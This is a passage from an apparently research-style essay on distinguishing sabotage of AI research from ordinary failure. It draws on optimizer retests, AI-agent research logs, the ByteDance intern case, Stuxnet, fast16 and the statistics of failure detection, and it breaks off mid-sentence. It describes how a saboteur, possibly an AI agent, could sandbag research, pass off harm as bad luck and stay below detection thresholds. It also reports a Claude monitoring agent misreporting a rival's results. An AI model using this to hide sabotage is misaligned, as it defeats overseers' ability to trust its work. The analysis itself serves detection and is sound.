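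*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the exercise with 20 newer changes. Only two passed its statistical test in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The test used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 changes and an overall rate of 5 percent, each change has to pass at 0.25 percent. This is strict enough that some of the 18 changes that failed may still help a little.

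One of the two surviving changes then failed at 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained the larger model with three different seeds, and every run ended in invalid numbers between steps 2,800 and 3,500. They blame the way this change places normalization around the feed-forward blocks. These were honest failures, though three crashes in such a narrow window might look like tampering.

Other retests concern optimizers that supposedly train models faster than AdamW, the standard version of Adam, which also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of them with a carefully tuned AdamW. They measured each optimizer's speedup as

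$$\frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{new}}}$$

where $D_{\text{new}}$ is the number of tokens the new optimizer trained on and $D_{\text{AdamW}}$ is the number AdamW would need to reach the same loss. Earlier papers had mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2. In the retest, the highest was 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the three optimizers still in the comparison managed only about 1.1. Even that didn't improve test scores. AdamW averaged 67.15 on ten benchmarks and an optimizer called Muon averaged 66.98, a gap smaller than the chance variation among Yamaguchi and colleagues' identical runs.

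The success rate here depends on the standard. Seven of the ten optimizers beat AdamW on the smaller models, but none doubled the speed of training, so a laboratory that had adopted any of them for that speedup would have been disappointed.

Most of the exaggeration came from weak baselines. Many papers had compared their optimizer with AdamW using the settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed of training without being any better than AdamW with a better learning rate.

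Sophia, one of the ten, had a subtler problem. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made the best rate for AdamW unusually low. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage in models below 500 million parameters.

*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that unequal tuning can also make a new method look worse than it is. An insider could deliberately tune the old method poorly to promote a bad idea, or tune the new method poorly to get a good one dropped. Colleagues who discovered the poor tuning would have good reason to think it was ordinary carelessness.

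Careful teams can also disagree. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models to compare 11 optimizers. In short runs with small batches, six methods beat AdamW. In longer runs, AdamW rose to second place. With larger batches, several methods that had done badly became competitive. Semenov and colleagues rank the optimizer MARS above Muon, but Wen and colleagues rank Muon higher and think the difference in batch size explains most of the disagreement. A researcher who recommended the wrong one could have cited a thorough, honest study in support.

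### The flaw in Muon

Muon did well enough in such tests that some developers adopted it for large models. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) showed that Muon can permanently disable part of a network.

Unlike Adam, Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters at once. It writes the averaged gradient $M$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of the different directions in the gradient, and then drops $\Sigma$:

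$$M=U\Sigma V^\top\quad\longrightarrow\quad UV^\top$$

Every direction now has the same strength, but the rows of the matrix may still receive very different updates. In the first matrices of a feed-forward block, each row belongs to one neuron, and there are usually more rows than columns. For a matrix of that shape, the update to row $i$ satisfies

$$\lVert (UV^\top)_i\rVert\le\frac{\lVert M_i\rVert}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

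where $M_i$ is row $i$ of the averaged gradient and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest strength in $\Sigma$. A neuron with very small gradients therefore gets a very small update, unless $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny too. It barely changes, so its gradients stay small, and it may never recover. Square matrices don't have this problem, because there $UV^\top$ gives every row the same length.

Clark reports in the newsletter *Import AI 457* that the researchers found more than one in four neurons in the affected layers were effectively dead by step 500. The neurons had started out healthy and died while the learning rate was still rising.

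Dewulf and colleagues then checked two released models that other teams had trained with Muon. They called a neuron dead if its share of the update was below 1 percent of the average and its activity was below 5 percent of the layer's median. In Rnj-1 (8.3 billion parameters), about 5,600 of 524,288 neurons met both conditions, mostly in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2 (33.4 billion parameters), 28.6 percent of the neurons in the first layer met both. Nearly all of these neurons were dead on every type of text tested. The researchers call this check preliminary because they couldn't watch the original training.

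It isn't clear how much the dead neurons hurt the model's performance. The researchers' 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 57.2 with their own optimizer, Aurora, which keeps the row updates equal, and 56.0 with Muon. But nearly all of that gain came from one test, MMLU, where the score rose from 29.7 to 38.8. A simpler fix also prevented neuron death, yet the model trained with it averaged only 55.5.

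Muon dates from 2024, so its users had up to two years to find the flaw. Other researchers had already noticed the uneven updates and published a correction, but training still worked and Muon often beat AdamW, so users had little reason to look for dead neurons. As with the gradient-accumulation bug, an insider who knew about the dead neurons could have done harm just by recommending a popular choice.

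### Ten thousand runs by AI agents

Human researchers rarely publish every experiment they try, but AI agents can leave a nearly complete log. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, has released a large one. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents competed in a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. They could change only the optimizer, the initial parameters and related settings. The best human result was 2,990 steps, while Claude Code reached 2,930 and Codex 2,950.

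The archive, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, contains 10,428 runs, 8,224 by Codex and 2,204 by Claude Code. Codex needed almost four times as many runs to reach a slightly worse result. A laboratory that saw only Codex's record could easily mistake the apparent waste for a deliberate slowdown.

The clearest failure rate comes from a phase in which the agents had to propose ideas that were new, not just combinations of known methods. They made 335 runs, and none of the ideas improved on the baseline. If each run had tested a separate idea with the same chance $p$ of success, the highest plausible value of $p$ (at 95 percent confidence) would follow from

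$$(1-p)^{335}=0.05$$

which gives about 0.9 percent. But the agents often made several runs for one idea. If they had only 30 ideas, the limit would be 9.5 percent. The number of runs is known exactly, but a failure rate for ideas requires someone to decide which runs belonged to the same idea.

Some of the failures were mistakes in testing. The agents sometimes dropped a new optimizer too early because they hadn't adjusted the learning rate for it. Prime Intellect gives SOAP as an example from the first phase, and versions of SOAP later became part of both agents' best recipes. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, although Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change during that period.

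The agents' reports were also unreliable. Claude Code searched for the wrong file names and wrongly reported that Codex had not repeated any of its novelty experiments with other seeds. A monitoring agent running Claude left out a Codex result of 2,949 steps because Codex hadn't formally saved it, but counted unsaved results from its own side. If a human researcher had done this to a rival, colleagues might have suspected bad faith. The logs contain no evidence that Claude intended to mislead anyone.

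In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the contest without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers the 153 attempts by 18 models. Again, no model found a fundamentally new method. Weaker models often rejected an idea after testing a single seed, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalization, the type of correction that prevents neuron death in Muon, because of scaling bugs in its own code.

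Results also varied widely by chance. Two attempts by the same model with the same software typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours of work. That difference is about 8 percent of the 690-step gap between the starting recipe and the human record, so an agent that deliberately gave up that much of the possible improvement would have looked like an honest but unlucky one.

### When honest agents make a model worse

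A failed idea in the speedrun only wastes time, because the agents can keep their previous recipe. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (October 2026), an agent could hand back a worse model than it had received. Over five rounds, the agent chose data for fine-tuning a small model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. After each round it saw practice scores in all five subjects. The researchers kept separate final tests hidden.

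Claude Code with Opus 5 lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 65.3 to 58.7 while raising its code score from 65.0 to 70.5. Both results are averages over three training seeds, and the drop in mathematics is much larger than chance alone would usually produce.

In all nine combinations of agent and model, the final mathematics score was lower than the starting score, though in one case by only 0.2 points. In six combinations, the score was below its starting value after every round. The decline occurred with all three agents, which ran models from three companies, but an investigator who looked at only one agent might have suspected a targeted attack on mathematical ability.

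Across all subjects, at least 19 of the 45 final scores were below the starting score. Later rounds often undid earlier gains. In seven of the nine combinations, the agent's last model wasn't the one with the best practice scores. Of the 35 subject scores in those seven combinations, 24 were lower at the end than in the round with the best practice scores. These agents therefore commonly hand back a worse model than an earlier one.

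### Choosing the wrong idea

A saboteur could persuade a laboratory to run the wrong experiment instead of spoiling the right one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experienced researchers agree on which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

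Before the discussion, estimated agreement was 53 percent, barely better than chance. After the discussion, it rose to 68 percent for judgments the researchers were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these at 77 percent. Some of the disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some arose because a researcher had misread a proposal.

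Suppose an honest expert picks the less favored proposal in 23 percent of such cases, and a saboteur always picks it. One bad choice then raises the odds of sabotage by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.23}\approx 4.3$$

If the chance of sabotage was 1 in 1,000 before the choice, it is now about 1 in 230. This evidence is weak, and it comes from pairs that the researchers had selected for being easy to agree on. With the 53 percent agreement from before the discussion, the choice would raise the chance of sabotage by a factor of only 2.1. The agreed choices may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones would succeed.

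A bad choice is even weaker evidence against an AI model. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference in 60 percent of the pairs, so the factor is 2.5. Two other advanced models did about as well as guessing.

AI systems may also propose worse ideas than human researchers do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with human papers from the same fields. Experts judged a sample without knowing who had written what, and the AI proposals trailed the human ones most on expected success. AI proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. The comparison somewhat favors the human ideas, because they had already survived long enough to become papers. It still suggests that a laboratory should expect more dead ends if it lets current models choose its research directions.

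### Failures that laboratories disclose

Laboratories sometimes publish ideas that didn't work. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 briefly lists unsuccessful attempts, including rewarding the model for individual steps of its reasoning and searching through possible answers with a method that had worked well in board games. Without the total number of ideas DeepSeek tried, we can't calculate a failure rate from the list.

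Spending figures at least cover a whole laboratory. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about \$500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. The other 90 percent paid for small experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

That 90 percent includes successful experiments and the practice runs that prepare a final run, because Epoch AI counts only the run that produced the released version as final, so it isn't a failure rate. But an attacker could waste a lot of money without touching a final run. If someone had misdirected 5 percent of the \$4.5 billion spent outside the final runs, the loss would have been \$225 million, nearly half of what OpenAI spent on the final runs.

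### Why this baseline is the weakest

The sources that allow a count give success rates from zero to 70 percent:

| Source | What researchers or agents tried | What counts as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* | 20 changes to the transformer | passes a strict test at 1.2 billion parameters | 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 optimizers | faster than tuned AdamW on smaller models | 7 |
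| Wen and colleagues | the same 10 optimizers | twice as fast as tuned AdamW | 0 |
| Prime Intellect | 335 runs with new ideas | better than the baseline | 0 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 45 subject scores | final score above the starting score | at most 26 |

A laboratory needs to know what share of its own proposed directions fail, and none of these rates measures that. The retests cover only published ideas, which had already looked successful to their inventors. Ideas that teams abandoned before publication probably fail more often.

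The published record also hides most failures. If a share $s$ of ideas works, and teams publish all of those but only a share $q$ of the rest, the success rate among published ideas is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,q}$$

With $s$ at 10 percent and $q$ at 5 percent, 69 percent of published ideas would be successes. A laboratory that used 69 percent as its baseline would be alarmed by its own 10 percent success rate, even though its researchers were as good as everyone else.

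A laboratory could instead count how many of its own ideas fail, especially if its staff recorded what they expected before each experiment. But the failure rate will change as AI agents take over more of the work. In Prime Intellect's August contest, Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent. The two models had different amounts of time, but a laboratory that switched from one model to another could still see its failure rate change greatly without any interference.

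Agents have one advantage over human researchers because their software can log every failed attempt automatically. Those logs could eventually supply the missing denominators. They would be least useful if the laboratory suspected the agent itself, because the baseline could already include its sabotage.

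## Known and alleged cases of sabotage

Few cases of suspected sabotage are public in enough detail to show how anyone distinguished sabotage from bad luck. One concerns AI training at the Chinese company ByteDance in 2024. The other two involve malware. Stuxnet broke centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and fast16 falsified the results of engineering simulations. In all three cases, the number of failures did not settle whether the cause was sabotage.

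### The intern at ByteDance

In a memo to staff dated 5 November 2024, ByteDance accused an intern of tampering with code that June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. According to the memo, the tampering significantly disrupted model training for a research project. ByteDance had dismissed him in August. Rumors online put the losses at tens of millions of dollars, and *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, mentions another rumor that more than 8,000 GPUs were involved. The company called these figures gross exaggerations and said the attack had affected only a research project in its commercial technology team.

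Xu reports in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (2024) that a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit against a former intern on 25 November. The company sought 8 million yuan (about \$1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode, it sued because the intern kept denying involvement. 凤凰网科技, citing a judgment seen by Bloomberg, reports that the court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to a later 凤凰网科技 article, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

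That month the intern gave his own account on a podcast. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares it with the other accounts. He said a new intern had been shutting down colleagues' jobs and the team's leader hadn't solved the problem, so he had used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze the new intern's jobs about five times in about ten days. He admitted this was wrong but denied poisoning a model. Former colleagues almost immediately published a long reply describing a much longer campaign.

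| Who gives the account | Period in 2024 | What the interference affected |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June and July | one research project |
| The intern | about ten days | one colleague's jobs, about five times |
| Former colleagues | mid-March to 30 July | two projects |

Only the colleagues' account describes the search for a cause. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarizes their timeline, which begins with an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. Training kept stalling, and 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) reports that it recovered only after the project's author downloaded a fresh copy of a model file from its public source. In a later check, the colleagues concluded that someone had altered the copy on the team's shared storage.

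After April, a video-generation project had similar trouble. The loss jumped, jobs quit without explanation, and the same code sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause until 30 July, when, according to the colleagues, they caught the intern in the act. The colleagues also allege that he disguised his changes as random faults.

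These are one side's claims, and the intern hadn't publicly answered them by mid-October. Reporters at 凤凰网科技 found that the three people who signed the reply had all been interns at ByteDance, and that two were lead authors on the video project. They were therefore in a position to know what happened, but that doesn't prove each allegation. Z Finance points out that the first project was too small to monopolize the team's GPUs, and that hidden faults would waste computing time instead of freeing it for others. Both points count against the intern's stated motive, but only if he also caused the earlier faults.

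No public account gives the normal failure rate of these projects. Wan and colleagues' count of incidents in ByteDance's language-model training works out to roughly 600 a day, and five stopped jobs in ten days would not have stood out among that many. If the colleagues who alleged the sabotage are right, even four months of interference looked like a technical problem to engineers in three cities.

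The team's best early clue was that a clean copy of the file stopped the stalls. They seem to have treated this as a repair at the time. If they had compared the two files then, they might have discovered the tampering months earlier, even without knowing how often training normally fails.

### Broken centrifuges at Natanz

The Stuxnet case has a published failure rate. Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed and often break. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article by a journalist who has written a book on Stuxnet, says that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet and that a Dutch mole installed it in the fall of 2007. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

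Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who put the normal failure rate at up to 10 percent a year. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant had 8,692 at its peak, and 94 days passed between the two inspection reports on either side of the replacement. At the normal rate, the number of failures in that time would have been at most about

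$$0.10\times 8692\times\frac{94}{365}\approx 224$$

The actual number was four to five times as high. PBS (2011) gives an estimate of about 2,000 broken centrifuges since the plant started in 2007, so roughly half of the failures happened in this short period. But the comparison depends heavily on the period chosen. Over a full year, a 10 percent failure rate would mean about 870 broken centrifuges, so 1,000 would hardly have stood out.

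A large excess also had possible natural causes. When one centrifuge crashes, the shock wave can destroy others connected to it, so failures come in groups. A batch of badly made parts could have a similar effect. The inspectors could see that something was wrong, but not what. Their reports list how many cascades (groups of 164 connected centrifuges) were working. The worst trouble was in a section of the plant called module A26, which had 18 cascades:

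| Date | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | at most 1 | 11 |

Production of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking, so someone who watched only the plant's output would have missed the problem. Albright and colleagues suggest that the operators may have quickly replaced broken machines in the cascades that were still enriching.

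Another possible explanation was that A26 had worse centrifuges than the older module next to it, which ran fairly well, but this didn't explain why the machines lasted so long before they failed. The older module was also an uncertain comparison, since Stuxnet could have attacked it too without leaving visible gaps if Iran replaced the broken machines fast enough. Sabotage was plausible at Natanz, where a foreign intelligence service had reportedly tampered with equipment at the pilot plant.

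Stuxnet was discovered because it spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash. According to Zero Day, it had gone undetected for three years. Security researchers analyzed the code, and Albright and colleagues compared it with what they knew about Iran's centrifuges. One setting in the code was a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, which a government official had told Albright's group in 2008 was normal for this type of centrifuge. Another was 1,410 hertz, close to the speed at which the centrifuge's rotor would fly apart.

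The code also helped explain why the attack was hard to notice. The malware alternated between a 15-minute attack and a 50-minute attack, with about 27 days between them, so it was interfering less than 0.1 percent of the time. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

The IAEA reported the 11 disconnected cascades in February 2010, but Albright and colleagues didn't link them to Stuxnet until December, once researchers had the code. They called their assessment preliminary because they couldn't confirm that the plant used the type of motor control that Stuxnet attacked. Iran's president had acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but the head of the country's atomic agency said that Iran had stopped the malware before it did any harm.

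Discovering the malware didn't give Iran a reliable baseline for later years. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that the centrifuges' performance had faltered again. The plant was producing more enriched uranium, about 150 kilograms a month, but it needed disproportionately more centrifuges to do so, 5,860 in all. Poor performance after the attack is not in itself evidence of another attack. According to *Zero Day*, however, Iranian engineers had come to suspect that any glitch might be sabotage, and this suspicion continued to hold back the program after they knew about the malware.

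### Wrong answers on every machine

The fast16 malware, whose main parts date from the summer of 2005, altered certain calculation programs as the computer loaded them, so that their results contained small, systematic errors. It left only these errors behind, whereas Stuxnet left broken machines that someone could count. The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of the malware, *fast16*, in April 2026.

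A month later, *Fast16*, a paper from another security company, Symantec, confirmed two of the targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware acted only in simulations of high explosives, and in most cases only after the density of the simulated material had passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Symantec's researchers say that uranium reaches this density only in an implosion bomb, and conclude that the attackers wanted to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

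In one version of the attack, the reported pressure was correct at a density of 30 and would have fallen to 1 percent of its true value at a density of 60. If the reduction followed a straight line, the share of the true pressure that engineers saw at density $\rho$ was

$$1-0.99\times\frac{\rho-30}{30}$$

This gives 99 percent at a density of 30.3, 95 percent at 31.5 and 90 percent at 33. David Albright, who also worked on the Stuxnet analysis, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found errors of 1 to 5 percent unusual. They might have concluded that their design had failed and spent months changing it.

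An engineer who distrusts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer, which usually exposes a random chip error. But fast16 spread through the local network and installed itself on the other computers too. Suppose computer $i$ reports

$$y_i=y+b+e_i$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $b$ is the error from the malware and $e_i$ is any error peculiar to that machine. The difference between two computers is then

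$$y_1-y_2=e_1-e_2$$

When an engineer compares results from two infected machines, the malware's error cancels out. If the machines otherwise work correctly, their results match exactly, and the engineer becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Adding more infected computers doesn't help. The comparison can reveal the error only if one result comes from outside the infected network, such as from a calculation on an isolated computer or a physical experiment. Albright believes that Iran's weapons research at the time relied on simulations without physical tests, so there may have been no experiment to contradict the simulations.

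The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. The malware's rules fall into nine or ten groups for different versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added a group for an older version after covering a newer one. Symantec's researchers suggest that the engineers had blamed the software and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers then added rules for that version. This is a guess based on the order of the rules. If it is right, the engineers made a sensible check for a software bug, and the attackers defeated that check as well.

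### Why fast16 stayed unexplained

Several things kept fast16 hidden. It was built to stay within its target's network, so it wasn't exposed by spreading further, as Stuxnet was. It also would not install where it detected any of 18 security products. Its victims had ordinary explanations for disappointing results, because Iran's weapons program had already struggled with design problems and gaps in scientific knowledge. A Symantec researcher also told Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers.

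The first public clue to the fast16 malware came in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed software that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, so that they could avoid disturbing friendly operations. The note next to fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". That October, someone uploaded a sample of the malware to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus programs. SentinelOne reports that almost none of them flag it even now.

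A SentinelOne researcher found the sample in 2019 but couldn't work out its purpose for years. He and a colleague later used AI to help analyze it. Even after they published the code's main features, its target was not obvious. In Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analyst reconstructed how the malware changed numbers but couldn't tell what they represented. One setting was 19.0, with no unit, which in hindsight was probably uranium's ordinary density of about 19 grams per cubic centimeter. Symantec's researchers had help from nuclear weapons specialists at Albright's institute. A security team could therefore have had the malicious code and still not known what damage it was doing.

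The leaked note suggests that the NSA knew about fast16 and considered it friendly, but an ally could have written it. Zero Day names the United States, Israel or another ally as likely authors, while Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "probably US in origin". Albright thinks the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran as the target, but he can't rule out North Korea or Syria. Nobody has publicly identified an infected site or shown that the malware delayed a weapon.

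The analysts also differ on what engineers would have concluded from the false results. In Zero Day's account, successful designs appeared to fail. Symantec's researchers found in tests that the malware made the simulated material compress more than it should have, but they leave open whether engineers would have seen a false failure, a false success or just inconsistent numbers.

The dates are also disputed. SentinelOne places fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet. The Chinese security company Antiy rejects this in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* and sees SentinelOne's publication as part of an American propaganda effort. Antiy's suspicion about the motive doesn't affect the technical findings, but its objection to the timeline is reasonable. Zero Day also describes the two operations as contemporaries, since Stuxnet's developers registered internet addresses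 for it in November 2005.

### The cases side by side

In each case, the convincing evidence was either a person's actions or the altered code, both more specific than the failures. But searching code for sabotage is unreliable when nobody knows where to look. In a 2026 test with altered research code, the best auditor scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

| Case | Baseline available | Signal | Route to discovery | Delay |
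|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | none published for these projects | stalls, jumps in the loss, unexplained exits | months of debugging, then colleagues caught the intern, by their account | ten days to four and a half months, depending on the account |
| Stuxnet | up to 10% of centrifuges failing per year | about 1,000 centrifuges replaced within months | malware spread and crashed outside computers | about three years |
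| fast16 | none known | simulations with disappointing or inconsistent results | name in a leaked file, then analysis of a sample | more than 20 years until a public explanation |

The table includes only sabotage that someone discovered, so its delays are probably shorter than typical. Published bug reports make bugs look easy to find for the same reason. A table compiled in March 2026 would have omitted fast16, even though a sample had been on VirusTotal for more than eight years.

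## The statistics of telling interference from chance

An attack that adds enough failures should eventually show up in the count. How long that takes depends on the size of the attack, the normal failure rate and how steady that rate is.

### Counting failures

The simplest model assumes that failures occur independently of each other at a constant average rate. The number of failures in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average for the period is $m$, the chance of exactly $k$ failures is

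$$P(k)=e^{-m}\,\frac{m^k}{k!}$$

The variance of this distribution equals its average, $m$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt m$. A laboratory that knows its average therefore knows how much scatter to expect.

Take a cluster of 4,000 servers with the rate from Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. It has 9.2 interruptions on an average day, with a standard deviation of 3.0. An attacker who adds 10 percent causes 0.92 more, which nobody could notice on a single day. Over many days the extra failures add up faster than the scatter does. If $\lambda$ is the normal daily rate and $\delta$ the attacker's addition, the number of days needed is about

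$$T=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{\lambda}+z_\beta\sqrt{\lambda+\delta}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $z_\alpha=1.645$, the test raises a false alarm in 5 percent of honest periods (it looks only for an excess, so it is one-sided). With $z_\beta=0.84$, it has a power of 80 percent. In the example, this gives

$$T=\left(\frac{1.645\times 3.03+0.84\times 3.18}{0.92}\right)^2\approx 70\text{ days}$$

The cluster would normally average 644 interruptions in 70 days, and the alarm goes off above 686. The attack raises the average to 708, an increase of about 10 percent. An attacker who adds only 5 percent could continue for about 270 days before the test became equally reliable.

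The laboratory can detect the attack much sooner if it sorts failures by cause and the attack affects a rare one. Numerical errors made up 5.5 percent of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted, or about 0.5 a day on this cluster. If all of the attacker's 0.92 extra failures a day look like numerical errors, the formula gives a detection time of about six days, though it is only a rough approximation for such small numbers. By exact calculation, an alarm at seven or more numerical errors in six days, when three are normal, has a false-alarm rate of 3.4 percent and catches the attack 75 percent of the time. An attacker who knew this would spread the damage over common causes of failure.

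### Failures that come in clusters

Real failures are often not independent, because one bad server can fail again and again. Suppose servers go bad at random and each then causes $X$ failures. The variance of the total count is larger than the Poisson model predicts by a factor of

$$\frac{E[X^2]}{E[X]}$$

where $E$ stands for the average over bad servers. Meta's 37 numerical interruptions came from seven servers, or 5.3 per server. If each of the seven had caused the same number, the variance would be 5.3 times the Poisson value, and unequal numbers would make it larger still.

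The time needed for detection grows by the same factor as the variance. If clustering makes the variance of the whole count five times larger, the laboratory needs about a year instead of 70 days to detect the 10 percent attack. For numerical errors, the time grows from six days to about a month.

Counting servers instead of failures avoids much of this problem. At Meta's ratio, another server in the example cluster would normally start producing numerical errors about every eleven days. If the attacker hits a different server each time, an alarm triggered by two or more newly affected servers within three days would catch the attack 81 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.3 percent. An attacker could avoid the alarm by hitting one server repeatedly, but engineers would probably then remove that server as defective.

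Clusters also appear when some servers are worse than others. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (2010) studies this effect for a Dutch nurse whom a court convicted of murder partly because so many incidents had happened during her shifts. If nurses differ in how many incidents they experience, the counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. The paper finds that modest differences can make a count that would otherwise be almost impossible only mildly unusual.

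The same calculation works for servers. Suppose servers fail once a year on average. If all servers are identical, the chance that a particular one fails ten or more times in a year is about 1 in 9 million. If their failure rates follow an exponential distribution, as the paper assumes for nurses, the chance is 1 in 1,024. A cluster of 4,000 servers would then have about four such servers every year, and a laboratory using the plain Poisson model would think each one had been sabotaged.

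### Many tests, repeated every day

A laboratory that watches many categories will get false alarms because it runs so many tests. Meta's table has 16 causes. If a laboratory tests each at the 5 percent level and the results are independent, it has a 56 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each test to about 0.3 percent. Detecting the attack on the rare category then takes about ten days instead of six, a short delay in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

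The correction has to include every pattern that would have caught someone's attention. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society on clusters of hospital deaths, gives the example of 1,000 events that fall at random over a year. A particular day has less than a 1 percent chance of eight or more events, but the chance that at least one day has that many is over 93 percent. An engineer who notices a terrible day and only then calculates how unlikely it was makes the mistake of ignoring the other days that could have stood out.

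Testing the total every morning creates the same problem, because each new test is another chance for a false alarm. Sequential methods deal with this by design. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running score of how much better an attack explains the data than chance does. For Poisson counts, the score after day $t$ is

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t\ln\frac{\lambda+\delta}{\lambda}-\delta\right)$$

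where $x_t$ is the number of failures that day. The method raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$. Since the score can't fall below zero, a long good period doesn't build up credit that would hide a later attack.

In the example, dividing everything by $\ln 1.1$ simplifies the calculation, so each day the laboratory adds the number of failures to the score and subtracts 9.65. Starting from zero, days with 12, 8 and 15 failures produce scores of 2.35, 0.70 and 6.05. On this scale, a threshold of roughly 30 gives about one false alarm a year. If an attacker doubled the failure rate, the score would usually reach 30 within four days.

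The average waiting times follow from formulas in Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. With $\mu=\delta/\sqrt\lambda$, they are

$$\text{time to a false alarm}=\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^h-h-1\right)$$

$$\text{time to detection}=\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{-h}+h-1\right)$$

These formulas treat the count as a smoothly changing quantity, so they are only approximate here. If the laboratory accepts one false alarm a year, it detects the 10 percent attack after about 45 days on average. With one false alarm every ten years, detection takes about 91 days. Reducing false alarms tenfold only doubles the delay. The laboratory also doesn't need to guess when the attack began. But these results assume that failures are independent and that the normal rate is known and constant.

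### The limit on hidden failures

Under those assumptions, an attacker can't keep adding failures at the same rate without eventually giving the attack away. After $T$ days, the normal count varies by about $\sqrt{\lambda T}$. If the attacker wants the total number of added failures, $A$, to stay within $k$ standard deviations, then

$$A\le k\sqrt{\lambda T}$$

An attacker who continues for four times as long can therefore add only twice as many failures in total, so the attack's daily rate must be half as high.

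Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels*, prove this for someone who adds packets to a computer network while a guard watches the traffic. They measure how far the normal and altered counts differ by their relative entropy $D$, and show that $D\le A^2/(\lambda T)$. For any test at all,

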